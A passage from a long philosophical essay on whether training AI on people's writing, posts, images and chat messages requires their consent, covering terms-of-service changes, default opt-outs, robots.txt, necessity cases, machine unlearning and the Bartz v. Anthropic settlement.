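In one of Dougherty's cases, a physician doesn't tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile. The patient, who is unwilling to become sterile, signs the consent form. The physician can't defend the operation by pointing to the signature, because the patient signed only because the physician stayed silent. Dougherty draws the general principle that if you have a duty to help someone make a decision, and they choose as they do because you failed in that duty, you can't use their choice to justify interfering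 with what is theirs. The same principle explains why consent is invalid when an officer extracts it by threatening unjust imprisonment.

Suppose instead that the missing information would have made no difference to the patient. Dougherty thinks the patient can still complain that the physician was negligent, but not that the physician acted against his will. A company that hides a training clause in its terms can't rely on the agreement of users who would have objected, and it has been negligent toward the rest. It usually can't tell which users would have objected.

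It is harder to define when consent is free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers think you coerce someone if you threaten to make her much worse off than she is now or ought to be if she refuses. Having no good alternative does not by itself make consent involuntary. If it did, nobody could consent to an unpleasant drug that would save their life. On one view, consent is involuntary only when the offer itself unfairly takes options away.

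Philosophers also disagree about whether consent has to be expressed. Dougherty imagines an anarchist who is willing to let anyone use their car but has never said so. A joyrider breaks in, drives it around and brings it back. Dougherty thinks the joyrider had no consent. *Consent Does Not Require Communication* (Alexander, Hurd and Westen 2016) argues that consent is an attitude, so it can exist even if nobody else knows about it. Some authors are like the anarchist. One commenter on Daily Nous' *Publishers Want To Sell Companies the Right to Train AI* was happy for anyone to use his work without restriction. On Alexander, Hurd and Westen's view, developers who trained on his work before he wrote this may have had his consent, but only by luck.

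A developer needs a sign of consent that it can check. In *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, Healey (2022) compares consent to a traffic light that both people can see and know the other can see, so each knows whether the other may go.

### What the consent covers

Suppose you invite a friend to stay in your summer house and tell her to bring her dog. You think she has a golden retriever, but she has a Labrador. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* uses this case to explain why private intentions don't settle what people have permitted. Because of the public meaning of your words, you consented to the Labrador even if you secretly wanted no Labradors. Likewise, if an author's permission was broad enough, it can cover AI training even if the author never thought about it.

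Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, holds that evidence determines what a person has consented to. Her consent covers an act if the evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that she meant it to. This evidence includes conventions, the context and what the other person knows about her. It also includes what the other person ought to have found out, often by asking her. How strong the evidence must be depends partly on the consequences of a misunderstanding.

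Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, thinks Dougherty's view confuses whether someone consented with whether the other person should have checked. Suppose you ask to use my garden for a party while I'm away. I nod and say yes, but a passing train drowns out my words, and I leave before you can ask again. Ichikawa would say that I did consent, but that you should still have checked. On Dougherty's view, my consent doesn't cover your party, because your evidence is too weak. For a developer relying on ambiguous terms, this disagreement determines whether it acted without consent or merely took a reckless chance that it had consent, though it should have asked in either case.

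Woodard's main worry is that the principle is hard to apply, because the two sides will often disagree about what evidence is reasonable. This is a serious problem for dinner guests and lovers, but less so for a company that can ask people for consent on a screen.

### Publishing on the open web

Someone who puts a page on the open web lets people read it and link to it, and by long custom lets search engines index it. When the man posted his advice in 2012, nothing suggested that he also meant to permit AI training. Unlike you with the dog, he hadn't given a broad permission that happened to include it.

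Many people who post today know that developers train on public pages, but expecting something isn't the same as permitting it. Someone who leaves a bicycle unlocked outside a station may expect it to be stolen without agreeing to the theft.

Some authors expressly permit reuse, as Wikipedia's editors do through their licence. A developer that relies on such a licence must also meet its conditions, such as giving credit, if those conditions apply to training.

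### Accepting terms of service

Websites have long needed a licence from users to display their posts. *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a note in the Texas Law Review, describes how platforms adapted these licences to cover AI without giving users anything extra. It points out that people who had joined long before had to grant the licence or leave. American law generally accepts this, and Meta didn't have to send its American users any special notice. Some platforms, though not Meta's, let Americans opt out of AI training on new posts.

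If the test is whether an offer unfairly takes options away, consent is more doubtful for existing users than for new ones. Someone who has never had an account can decline the terms and be no worse off, but someone who has kept her photographs, friends and customers on a platform for fifteen years could lose them unless she agrees. Whether this is coercion depends on what the platform owed her. A company that may close a free service can presumably change its terms, but she built up her account under the old ones, and the company could have applied the new terms only to what she posted afterwards. Her consent is therefore most doubtful for her old posts.

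She also has to know about the clause. When Adobe updated the terms of its design software, it reserved the right to access users' work "through both automated and manual methods". Customers took this as preparation for AI training, and after an outcry the company had to explain more than once that it had no such plan. If they hadn't noticed the clause, the company could have treated everyone's click as agreement. By Dougherty's principle, such a click can't justify training on the work of people who would have objected if the company had told them plainly.

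### Leaving a setting on

Chatbot companies often train on users' messages unless users opt out. Stanford researchers who read the privacy policies of six leading American developers in 2025 concluded that all six appeared to train on chats by default. That August, Anthropic, which had generally not trained on its ordinary users' chats, announced that it would do so if they allowed it. It showed existing users a window with new terms to accept, in which the switch that permitted training was already on. The change did not apply to business customers.

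Silence can be consent. Suppose the chair of a meeting proposes Tuesday for the next meeting, asks for objections and hears none. Everyone has agreed, because they all heard the question, knew that silence would mean yes, and could easily have spoken up. Philosophers call this tacit consent.

Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions*, argues that, under certain background conditions, people who never opted out of organ donation actually consented by their silence, so taking their organs after death doesn't depend on presuming that they would have agreed. MacKay (2015), in *Opt-out and consent*, denies that their silence was consent, but allows that other considerations may justify the system. In *Understanding (and) consent*, Saunders replies that no act is consent by nature, so the state can specify which acts will count.

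A signature means yes only because we treat it that way, as Saunders says, but that doesn't let whoever wants a yes decide what counts as one. If a stranger writes that he will borrow your car on Friday unless he hears from you, and you don't reply, you haven't agreed to lend it. Committee members have accepted the chair's procedures, and a state can at least claim authority to set the rules and make them widely known. A company that wants people's data is more like the stranger, unless those people have already agreed that their silence will count as consent.

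A chatbot's users have agreed to deal with the company, so their silence could count as consent if the question was clear and refusing was easy. A setting several menus deep doesn't meet these conditions, because many users never learn that they are being asked. A window like Anthropic's comes closer, since every user sees it. But if the switch is already on, a user who clicks "accept" may have agreed to training or may have been in a hurry. The company could remove the doubt with two equally prominent buttons. It would lose almost nothing by doing so except the data of people who would say no, so Dougherty's test counts against relying on the click.

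An opt-out for the whole web is a poor way to establish consent. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that authors can't find every copy of their work online or register an objection with every AI company, and that objecting achieves little once a model has trained on the work. A developer can't tell from a painter's silence whether she is content, unaware or too busy to object.

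### When a publisher signs for the author

Taylor & Francis, which owns the academic publisher Routledge, gave Microsoft access to its books to help improve AI systems. Daily Nous reports that the company didn't seek its authors' permission. A Routledge author who commented on Leiter Reports' *Should book authors consent to having generative AI train on their work?* complained that it hadn't even told them.

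The publisher can reply that its authors had signed contracts, but the strength of that reply depends on what they signed. If you sell your house, the buyer may let in anyone he likes. An encyclopedia entry also called *The Scope of Consent* points out that letting in a friend doesn't give her friends permission to enter. Academic contracts can fall between the two. Authors may hand over their copyright, or let the publisher sell particular rights such as translations. A clause about translations is poor evidence that an author meant to permit AI training. A clause covering every use in every medium is much better evidence, even if the author, like the host who forgot about Labradors, didn't have that particular use in mind.

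But Dougherty's test also depends on what the publisher could have found out, and the publisher had a relationship with its authors. Other presses did ask their authors. Cambridge University Press sent authors a new agreement that covered large language models by name and offered 20% of the net revenue from each licence. The philosopher Tom Cochrane agreed, partly because he preferred an AI that reported his book accurately to one that made things up. MIT Press also asked, in November 2024.

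I think the Routledge author has a fair complaint, though mainly against the publisher. Microsoft dealt with the company that appeared to hold the rights, and training on a book probably doesn't wrong its author. But the publisher sold the right to train on its authors' books, which they couldn't have expected it to do, and it could have written to them first.

### What people would have said

The same author "might well have consented in exchange for payment" of at least three figures. That doesn't show she would have accepted what the publisher did, because under the deal she might have agreed to, she would have got the money. People are often willing to sell what they wouldn't give away, so a developer can't use consent to one arrangement to justify another.

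Even if people would have agreed to the same deal, it is unclear why their hypothetical consent should matter. Fox (2014), in *Party to the Hypothetical Contract*, traces the modern doubts to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who denied that hypothetical consent can bind someone as actual consent does. If you would have sold me a painting for £100 yesterday, I still can't take it today and leave £100 on your table.

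Yet doctors rightly treat an unconscious patient as they think she would wish. Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, explains this by separating two things that people want from autonomy. Sovereignty is having the last word, and non-alienation is having a life that fits your deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent can't give the patient the last word, but it can help doctors treat her in a way that fits her values.

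Guessing what people would say gives developers limited help. If an author has died or can't be found, considering what she would have wanted is a way of respecting her, and a developer might reasonably look at what she said about copying or about machines. But a developer can ask a chatbot's users and let them decide, so a guess about their answer is no substitute for asking them.

It may also be hard to guess what people would say. Another commenter on Daily Nous would say yes "a thousand time" to a free public AI library. Some Leiter Reports readers refuse outright, while one thinks training requires nobody's consent. As with the biobank donors, many people's answers depend on who is asking and what for.

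### What people do say

Opinion surveys at least show which guess about consent is safer. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), Loakman and Lin asked people in 2025 whether companies should be allowed to train on public data without copyright holders' explicit consent.

| Group | Against | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| 76 AI practitioners, in universities and industry | 64% | 31% |
| 212 members of the public | 90% | 4% |

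These were not random samples. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and SurveySwap, and most respondents lived in Europe. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to take part. Even so, it is striking that most of the practitioners surveyed opposed a practice their own field depends on.

The UK government's consultation on copyright and AI gave a similar result. It received 11,514 responses, 10,112 of them through an online portal, according to the footnotes to *Dream machine*. Of the portal responses, 88% favoured licensing as the default rule and only 3% supported the government's preferred option, which would let developers train unless rights holders opted out. Consultations attract people with something at stake, so these figures are a better guide to the views of authors and artists than to those of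 the country as a whole.

Using an AI tool doesn't mean agreeing to how its maker built it. An Adobe survey of 16,000 creators in eight countries found that 86% used creative generative AI, and a developer might cite this as evidence that creators accept AI in practice. But a novelist can use a chatbot to check her spelling and still object to the company training on her drafts.

These figures count heavily against presumed consent, which is reasonable only if most people would agree, as most unconscious patients would agree to a life-saving operation. If anything like 90% of people are against training without consent, a developer that knows nothing else about an author should presume that she would want to be asked. The figures also count against treating silence as a yes. Critics of Saunders think that a consent procedure should track what people approve of. Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out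 donation and tacit consent*, replies that even if this is required, an opt-out system for organs can do it. An opt-out system for AI training can hardly do it where most people disapprove and few of them get round to objecting.

The figures don't prove that training wrongs anyone. Even if most authors voted for a rule that critics must ask before quoting them, a critic who quoted without asking wouldn't wrong them. Loakman and Lin also asked what companies should be allowed to do, not about the respondents' own data. Someone could be happy for developers to use her work and still think they should have to ask. So the survey is better evidence of the rules people want than of whether each person would have consented.

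### When the answer was no

When a person has refused, we don't have to guess what she decided. Her refusal also doesn't have to meet the same standards as consent. Suppose a patient turns down a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood a medical fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his doctors still may not force it on him, although a yes based on a similar mistake might well have been invalid. So if a user refuses to let a company train on her messages because she wrongly thinks its engineers will read them, the company may explain and ask again, but it can't ignore her refusal.

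Ignoring a refusal seems worse than never asking. The napper who slept in your bed might say he thought you wouldn't mind. If you had told him no, he would lose that excuse, and he would be treating your answer as if it didn't count. Healey (2022) argues that when we tell people to stay out, we want them to stay out because we told them to. A site owner who has to block a crawler that ignored her refusal still controls her site, but the developer hasn't respected her refusal. However, Healey makes this argument mainly about friends and lovers, and allows that it may fit business dealings less well.

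We shouldn't treat not asking as nearly innocent, because then a company that expected people to refuse would do best not to ask. Someone who avoids a question because he knows what the answer will be is hardly better than someone who asks and ignores the answer. Given the survey results above, a developer that could easily ask its users but doesn't can't plausibly say it assumed they wouldn't mind.

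A refusal alone doesn't create a claim, so the novelist can't forbid training on her out-of-print book by sending a letter. But a company that asks for consent can create one, because it leads people to expect that it will act on their answer. If a developer asked the man with the tap whether it could use his advice and then trained on it after he said no, it would wrong him, even though it could have used the advice without asking.

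### Notices to crawlers

Most refusals on the web are instructions to crawlers in robots.txt, which dates from 1994. Nothing stops a crawler from ignoring them.

Many more sites now use robots.txt files to ask crawlers to stay out. Shayne Longpre and other researchers published an audit in 2024 of 14,000 web domains that supply AI corpora. Within a year, robots.txt rules had come to fully restrict about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used corpus, and over 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Sites' terms of service restricted crawling for about 45% of the corpus.

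Crawlers don't reliably obey the rules in websites' robots.txt files. Hutiri and colleagues cite research in which compliance fell as the rules became stricter. Many bots rarely checked the file, and some posed as other bots that faced fewer restrictions. Other researchers found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large collection of images and captions for training AI. A copyright notice is weaker evidence of refusal than a do-not-scrape notice because it mainly asserts ownership and doesn't mention training.

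Interpreting robots.txt can be hard even for a developer that wants to obey it. An owner may have barred crawlers years ago to keep the site from slowing down, with no thought of AI. Another may have barred one company's crawler by name without knowing about the rest. Dougherty's test for consent suggests how to read such rules. If an owner has turned away every AI crawler she had heard of, there is good evidence that she would turn away a new one, and its operator can usually write to her and ask. (Newer standards let owners state their wishes about AI directly.)

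An empty robots.txt doesn't show that anyone has agreed to AI training. An illustrator who posts on Instagram, for example, can't edit Instagram's file. She can write under her pictures that she doesn't want anyone to train AI on them. Simple crawlers won't understand the sentence, but it is still a refusal, because it is in plain words where the developer's software collects the pictures. A company that makes language models almost certainly has software that can read it.

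## When use without consent is justified, and what is still owed

A developer that trains on data against someone's claim may still have acted rightly, as John did when he ate the pie. But it has to show that its reasons were strong enough to permit the training, and it may owe the person something afterwards.

### Docking in a storm

In 1904 a storm caught the Ploof family sailing on Lake Champlain, and they tied their boat to a dock on a stranger's island. The owner's servant untied it, and the storm wrecked the boat and injured the family. In 1908 the Vermont Supreme Court let the Ploofs sue because the emergency had entitled them to use the dock without the owner's permission.

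Gordon also cites a 1910 Minnesota case in which a ship stayed tied to a dock during a storm after its permission to be there had ended. The court accepted that the crew could do this but made the shipowner pay for the damage to the dock.

Joel Feinberg gives a similar example. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker does nothing wrong but should compensate the owner. Feinberg and Thomson would both say the hiker owes compensation because the owner's claim survived the emergency.

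Another explanation is that the shipowner saved a valuable ship at the dock owner's expense, and perhaps whoever gets the benefit should bear the cost. This doesn't require any surviving claim. To separate the two explanations, suppose the hiker finds the cabin unlocked, sits out the storm on the floor and uses nothing. There is no cost to pay, but it still seems that he should leave a note saying who he was and thanking the owner. If so, something can be owed even after a harmless and justified infringement, although much less than the price of the furniture.

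These cases also set a demanding standard. The Ploofs might have drowned, while the dock's owner risked only some wear. The Ploofs had no time to ask, and they needed that particular dock. A developer almost never needs one particular person's messages, because millions of other people's messages would do as well. The exceptions are people whose data is rare, such as the last speakers of a language, and they are usually few enough to ask.

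### Public benefit and private profit

Suppose a new disease is spreading and a hospital wants to train a model to predict which patients will need a ventilator. It has notes on 5,000 earlier patients, many of whom have died or are too ill to consent. It removes their names, uses the notes only for this model and tells the survivors afterwards. This use seems justified even if the patients have a claim over their notes. If one of them had refused, the hospital could leave out that patient's notes and the model would be almost as good.

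*Private Necessity* (Sussmann 1967) distinguishes a "public champion", who pulls down a house to stop a fire that threatens a town, from someone who damages another person's property to protect their own interests. American law draws this distinction explicitly, but English and Canadian courts generally don't. Under American law, the public champion usually owes the house's owner nothing, while someone protecting their own interests has to pay for the damage. Most AI training seems closer to the second case, because it is for products that a company sells.

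Developers would prefer to be public champions. Making a profit doesn't rule this out, since a company that sells a vaccine still saves lives. But a public benefit can at most justify the use, and doesn't by itself entitle the company to keep all the money. Gordon favours excusing, as fair use, socially valuable uses that are unlikely to come about through purchase, for instance because the user can't capture the benefits and so can't afford a licence. This fits a university group that gives away a model for a minority language better than it fits a company with millions of paying subscribers.

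The benefit must also depend on using the data without consent. If a company could have built nearly the same model from the messages of users who said yes, the model's benefits don't justify using the messages of those who said no. Even if users have a duty to contribute, that wouldn't entitle the company to take their messages.

### What it would cost to ask

In mid-2025 President Donald Trump said that paying for every article or book an AI program learns from is "not doable". In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) quote this as typical of one side of the debate. They count about 280 licensing deals between AI companies and rights holders by April 2026. These deals show that companies can ask large rights holders for permission, but not that they can ask everybody.

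We can estimate the cost of finding and contacting authors from the Bartz settlement, described below. Its administrator sent notices to 594,945 people who might hold rights in about 482,000 books. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the administrator expected to spend about $15 million in all, which is $25 a person or $31 a book. The table applies these figures to novelists and to the people who wrote Olmo 3's 3.15 billion web documents. It also includes a chatbot company that asks its users for consent on a screen.

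| People to ask | Assumptions | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Authors and publishers of 200,000 novels | $31 a book | $6.2 million |
| 100 million chatbot users | 10 seconds each, with their time worth $20 an hour | $5.6 million, in users' time |
| Authors of 3.15 billion web pages | 10 pages per author, $25 a person | $7.9 billion |

The settlement's costs include processing claims and publicity, so they may overstate the cost of asking for consent. But the books all had copyright registrations, and more than 170 publishers helped find their authors. Web pages often have no named author, and many of their authors couldn't be found no matter how much was spent.

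People who are contacted also may not answer. Rights holders had claimed 91.3% of the books in the settlement by April 2026, but each book was worth about $3,000 to them. A web author has little reason to reply about a page that might earn ten cents. If one in twenty agreed, the developer would have spent $7.9 billion to get permission for about 158 million pages, or $50 a page.

So it is impracticable to ask every author on the web, but practicable to ask novelists. Asking them would cost $6.2 million, a sixteenth of the $100 million that Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending on licences, though the licences would be extra. Asking chatbot users is easier still. Jurcys and Fenwick hope that AI agents will eventually negotiate for individual creators, which could make asking cheaper, though they warn that the agents may collude or fail to coordinate.

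A developer that can't ask everyone could also train only on data it has permission to use. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained in 2025 on the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, performed about as well as Meta's 2023 Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. In *SHARE*, Gonçalves, de Jager and colleagues (2026) trained models for the humanities and social sciences on Wikipedia, old books from Project Gutenberg and academic papers. On the researchers' own test of predicting such texts, the models came close to Microsoft's Phi-4, which had trained on about 100 times as many tokens.

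These results have limits. Most of SHARE's papers were open access, which doesn't always include permission to train on them, and only a small part came from agreements with publishers and authors. The test also covered only one kind of text, and predicting that text well is much easier than being a good general assistant. A developer that used only permitted data would still have a model, though probably a worse one than its best competitors have.

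It wouldn't have to go that far, because it needs permission only from people who have a claim. Most web authors, like the man with the tap, probably have no claim against training. The strongest claims belong to patients, chatbot users and people in intimate pictures. Hospitals can ask their patients, chatbot companies can ask their users, and a developer can try to filter out the pictures, as Olmo 3's developers filtered out documents with government ID numbers. So the people who are hardest to ask are mostly those whose permission is least needed. The woman's brother is one exception, because he has some claim over information about his illness and no developer would know how to find him.

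### When rivals do not ask

Meta's staff gave competition as one reason for using pirated books. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* quotes an employee who called LibGen essential for matching the best models, and reports that Meta believed OpenAI and Mistral were using the same sources.

If this means that the authors' books would have ended up in some model anyway, it may show that Meta made the authors no worse off. But it doesn't excuse Meta, just as someone who naps in another person's home without permission isn't excused because somebody else was about to do the same.

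A better version of the argument is that if only scrupulous companies ask for consent, unscrupulous ones will win the market, and people's wishes will count for even less. This is a good reason for a company to support a law that requires its rivals to ask too, but a weaker reason to use data without asking, since each rival can make the same excuse.

Jurcys and Fenwick report a similar argument about countries, that the United States needs free use of copyrighted works to win the AI race with China. Even if this is true, the US Constitution requires governments to pay for private property they take for urgent public purposes. National need might therefore justify a compulsory licence, which is different from letting each company decide for itself that it needn't ask or pay.

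### Many small infringements

Suppose a company trains on the messages of a million users who had told it not to, and the model retains none of the messages. Each user has only a small complaint. The company might say it would be absurd to give up a useful product over something so trivial.

This compares one person's complaint with the benefit of the whole model. Her messages contributed almost nothing to that benefit, so the company could have left them out with almost no loss in performance. One could instead compare all the complaints with what all million users contributed. If their messages were 1% of the data, and performance grows with data as described earlier, leaving them out would make the model about 0.4% worse, which is a poor reason to override a million refusals.

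It is less clear whether a million small wrongs add up to a serious one. If a bank clerk moves one cent from each of a million accounts to his own, each customer's loss is trivial. Contractualists such as Scanlon are reluctant to add up such small complaints, because nobody bears the total. But the clerk has stolen $10,000, which is a serious theft. The total affects how badly he behaved and what punishment he deserves, though he still owes each customer only a cent and an explanation. Similarly, the company seems to have done something serious, even though no user can demand much from it.

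The philosopher Derek Parfit described a better-known case in which a thousand torturers each increase their victims' pain by an amount too small to notice, but together cause agony. The small effects there accumulate in the same people, whereas in training they are usually spread across many. But they can also accumulate in one person. A single message about a headache reveals little, but ten years of a woman's messages could reveal most of her life, and her claim over them is much stronger.

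We can add up people's claims only if they have claims as individuals. If the man with the tap has no claim, three billion people like him have none either, although together they may have interests in how AI affects their trades or the web.

### Notice, credit, payment and apology

A company that has infringed someone's claim should normally tell them, because without notice they can't ask for anything else. Telling people can upset them, but a company that keeps quiet about a harmless use to be kind is deciding for them what they should know. The napper could defend silence in the same way, and the defense is especially hard to accept from a company that would save money by keeping quiet. For a slight infringement, it may be enough to publish what happened and let people check whether it affected them. A user whose refusal the company ignored should get a message.

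Credit matters mainly to authors. It is a natural remedy when someone has used their work without acknowledgement, but it does not help a patient, who would rather not have her name published.

Payment makes sense if the use caused a loss or if the company profited from acting against a claim, as the hotel owner did with his neighbour's cave, but it can't restore a user's control over her messages. A company that apologises admits that it shouldn't have acted as it did, so an apology fits an unjustified use better than a justified one. The hospital in the epidemic owes its patients an explanation, and perhaps thanks, but needn't say that it was wrong to train the model. A company that ignored its users' refusals should apologise and stop.

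### Removing data from a trained model

Deleting a document from a corpus is easy if the developer hasn't published the corpus. Deletion keeps the document out of the next model but doesn't change the current one.

The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the document. Doing this for every request is far too expensive, but a developer can collect requests and honour them all when it trains a new model. The cheaper alternative is machine unlearning. In a simple form, software computes the same gradient as in ordinary training but moves the weights the opposite way, so the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text. The developer usually trains the model on other text at the same time to keep its general abilities.

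It is hard to tell whether unlearning has removed text from a model or only made it harder to reach. In work presented in 2025, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of rounding an unlearned model's weights to save memory, a common step called quantisation. Models treated with methods designed to preserve their general abilities retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average. After rounding to four bits per weight, this rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often gave the same values as it would have for the original model. The 2026 experiments on book extraction also suggest that text can remain in a model when it is hard to reach, because fine-tuning got models to produce long passages that they normally refuse to give.

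Leaving text out before training works much better than trying to remove its influence afterward. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology from a corpus before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering stayed effective through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as methods applied after training could withstand. Filtering out a subject area is different from leaving out one person's letter, but the results are a reason to respect refusals before training.

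If a use is harmless because the model retained nothing, unlearning has little to remove. Unlearning matters most, and its failures are most serious, when a model can output someone's address or large parts of a book. Filtering the model's output can help in the meantime, but only on a service the developer controls.

### The Bartz settlement

The largest payment so far for using books without permission came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit three authors filed in August 2024. According to Wolters Kluwer, Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from two shadow libraries, LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, and also bought and scanned millions of others.

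Judge Alsup ruled for Anthropic on training with lawfully acquired books but not on the pirated copies. He then allowed the three authors who sued to represent other rights holders, but only over the piracy, so the ruling on training applies only to those three, as the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains. The case covered 482,460 books, and US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone knowingly infringes, so in theory Anthropic could have owed about $72 billion. It agreed in August 2025 to pay $1.5 billion.

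After the court cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.6 million, Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reported a calculation that the settlement would pay $3,127.28 for each of the 440,490 books claimed. By default, authors and publishers split this equally if the publisher still holds the rights, except for educational books.

Anthropic also has to destroy the pirated copies. The authors and publishers gave up their claims over its copying up to 25 August 2025, but kept any claims over what its models output or over anything it does later. The settlement gives Anthropic no licence for future training. Some rights holders asked for more, including credit in the models' answers and deletion of the models, but the court said these requests went beyond the settlement.

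The payment was for pirated copies, not for training as such. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) says that Anthropic used those copies to train its chatbot, Claude. But the court order records Anthropic's statement that no part of the two collections was in the training data of any model it had released commercially.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Two groups of lawyers appealed over fees in August, and a rights holder who objected to the settlement filed a late appeal. According to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the parties agree the settlement has taken effect, assuming no late appeal goes ahead. The first payments, of $2,203.56 a book, were due in the week of 23 November. Authors and publishers should get the remaining 30% or so after Anthropic makes its last deposit,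 due within 30 days of its stock-market listing in mid-November. About 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement are suing separately.

The payments don't measure harm, since $3,000 is far more than the royalty on one lost sale. American law sets minimum damages for registered works so that their owners don't have to prove a loss, and Anthropic had strong reasons to avoid a trial whatever it thought it owed. The Havasupai settlement included an apology and the return of the blood, which address the loss of control more directly than money does.

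The settlement also left out books that nobody had registered with the US Copyright Office in time, although Anthropic had treated their authors in the same way as the others. One publisher, Macmillan, accepted responsibility for failing to register some of its authors' books. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) quotes Macmillan as promising to pay those authors what they would have received. They will get an admission of fault and the money from their publisher, not from the company that downloaded their books.

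## Four cases judged from start to finish

This section applies the six questions, in order, to an imaginary novelist, patient, illustrator and chatbot user. The numbers are realistic. The illustrator has pictures in a collection of two billion images, and the other three have text in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Llama 3.1's. Prompts designed to make the models reproduce their training data produce none of these people's text or pictures.

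### The novelist

Her historical novel, about 130,000 tokens long, is one of 300,000 books in the corpus. The developer bought a new copy for $18, cut off the spine and scanned the pages. Anthropic did the same with many printed books, a practice Loakman and Lin call exploiting a loophole. The novel sells about 800 copies a year, and its sales have tracked those of similar novels outside the corpus since the model's release. Customers use the model for office letters and code.

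The developer hasn't harmed her. She is a dollar or two better off, because she earned a royalty on the copy it bought. A licence would have earned her more, but not getting one is a loss only if the developer owed her one.

The training could still have wronged her if she had a claim against it. The novel reveals nothing private and she never dealt with the developer, so she has no claim under privacy or research ethics. On Kant's and Drassinower's view of books as speech, she has no claim because nobody has delivered hers to an audience. Unlike the napper, who used somebody else's bed, the developer used its own copy. On Healey's account, she would need an interest strong enough to justify rejecting a principle that lets buyers analyse the books they buy, and it is hard to name one. Only Moore's labour theory clearly gives her a claim against the training, and it would give her one against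 human learning too.

The developer did not ask her before using her data, but she had no claim to waive, so the use needs no justification. The arguments from free-riding, unjust enrichment and exploitation all failed to show that the developer owes her a share of its earnings, so it owes her nothing.

### The patient

Between 2016 and 2020, a woman with Crohn's disease wrote 240 posts, about 36,000 tokens in total, under her real name on a forum where people with the illness compare treatments and which anyone can read. A developer trained a model on the posts without removing her name. It then ran 2,000 prompts that mentioned her, and any true statements about her in the answers were guesses.

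She is no worse off, and she doesn't know. Finding out might upset her. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which collects social media users' complaints about AI, quotes someone who was "completely horrified" to learn that two years of posts had gone into training. But as before, distress is an awkward basis for a complaint.

Unlike the novelist's case, hers raises the problem that the developer may just have been lucky. Bowen's *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging* (2022) describes a woman whose housemate plays Russian roulette with her while she sleeps. No bullet fires, and her life goes on as before. Bowen thinks the housemate violates her rights without harming her, because rights should protect our wellbeing in circumstances that could easily have come about, not only in those that did. Meeting this "Safety Condition" is necessary for a right but not sufficient. Models tend to memorise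 repeated text, so if a few dozen websites had copied the patient's posts, the model might have been able to name her illness. The developer took no precautions against this.

While the posts are online, anyone can find them by searching her name, so a leak would add little to what her employer could quickly learn. But if she deletes them, a model that had memorised them would continue to disclose her illness.

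Her other claims vary in strength. She published the information herself and nobody at the company read it, so the control and access accounts of privacy don't support her claim. The Common Rule would exempt a study of public posts. Her claim is stronger under Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, because the forum resembles the support group for patients' families.

She never agreed to the training. The Prindle Institute (2023), an ethics centre, doubts that people who uploaded their work before generative AI was widely known could have consented to training even tacitly. Leaving her name in is also hard to justify. The developer could have asked the forum's operator to message its members, or had software remove their names. So the developer has probably wronged her slightly, though this is the hardest of the four cases to decide. It owes her a public notice that it used the forum, and should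 leave her posts out of the next model if she asks.

### The illustrator

An artist's website shows 1,200 of her pictures. She has put a notice on every page that nobody may use them to train AI, and her robots.txt file bars AI crawlers. A crawler copies all of them anyway, about 2.4 gigabytes. Her hosting plan covers the traffic, so this costs her nothing. The image generator trained on the pictures can't imitate her, and she loses no commissions.

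She is unharmed, but her complaint is much like the owner's complaint about the nap. In *Authority and Coercion*, Ripstein follows Kant in distinguishing several ways of interfering with someone's freedom, including taking away the means she uses to pursue her purposes and using her means for purposes she doesn't share. The crawler did the second, because it made her website supply data to a developer she had turned away. She only rents the server, but a tenant can also keep visitors out of a flat.

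Owens and Taylor would look for a convention, and robots.txt has been one since 1994. McIntyre's comparison with a gallery that bans cameras also fits. These arguments support a claim against the crawling, but not against every way of training on her pictures. *AI Art is Theft* also counts the training itself as theft of her labour, but she doesn't need that argument to object to the crawling.

She refused, both in words and in a file that software can read. The developer has no good excuse, since it could have left out 1,200 pictures in two billion with practically no loss. It should delete the pictures, apologise and set its crawlers to obey such notices. It also saved the price of a licence, which would be $24 to $48 at the two to four cents an image that Freepik reportedly received.

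*Neglecting Others and Making It Up to Them* criticises the common idea that people make up for a wrong only by repairing the damage. If that idea were right, a developer that had done no damage would have nothing to make up for.

### The chatbot user

A woman has had 461 conversations with a chatbot, the average among the 300 ChatGPT users who shared their histories for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026). Like 45% of those users, she has asked it for medical advice. She has also described her mother's dementia. The setting that permits training was on by default, several menus deep, and she has never opened that menu. The company removed names from her conversations and trained on all of them. No employee read her messages.

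The training has left her no worse off, but research ethics and Healey's legitimate expectations both support her claim to have been wronged, since she gave the company her messages only to get answers. Moore's account of privacy as control also supports her claim, but on the access account she has lost no privacy, because nobody learned anything. Ripstein's view is harder to apply because the conversations are on the company's own computers, so the answer depends on whether she still has the right to control her words.

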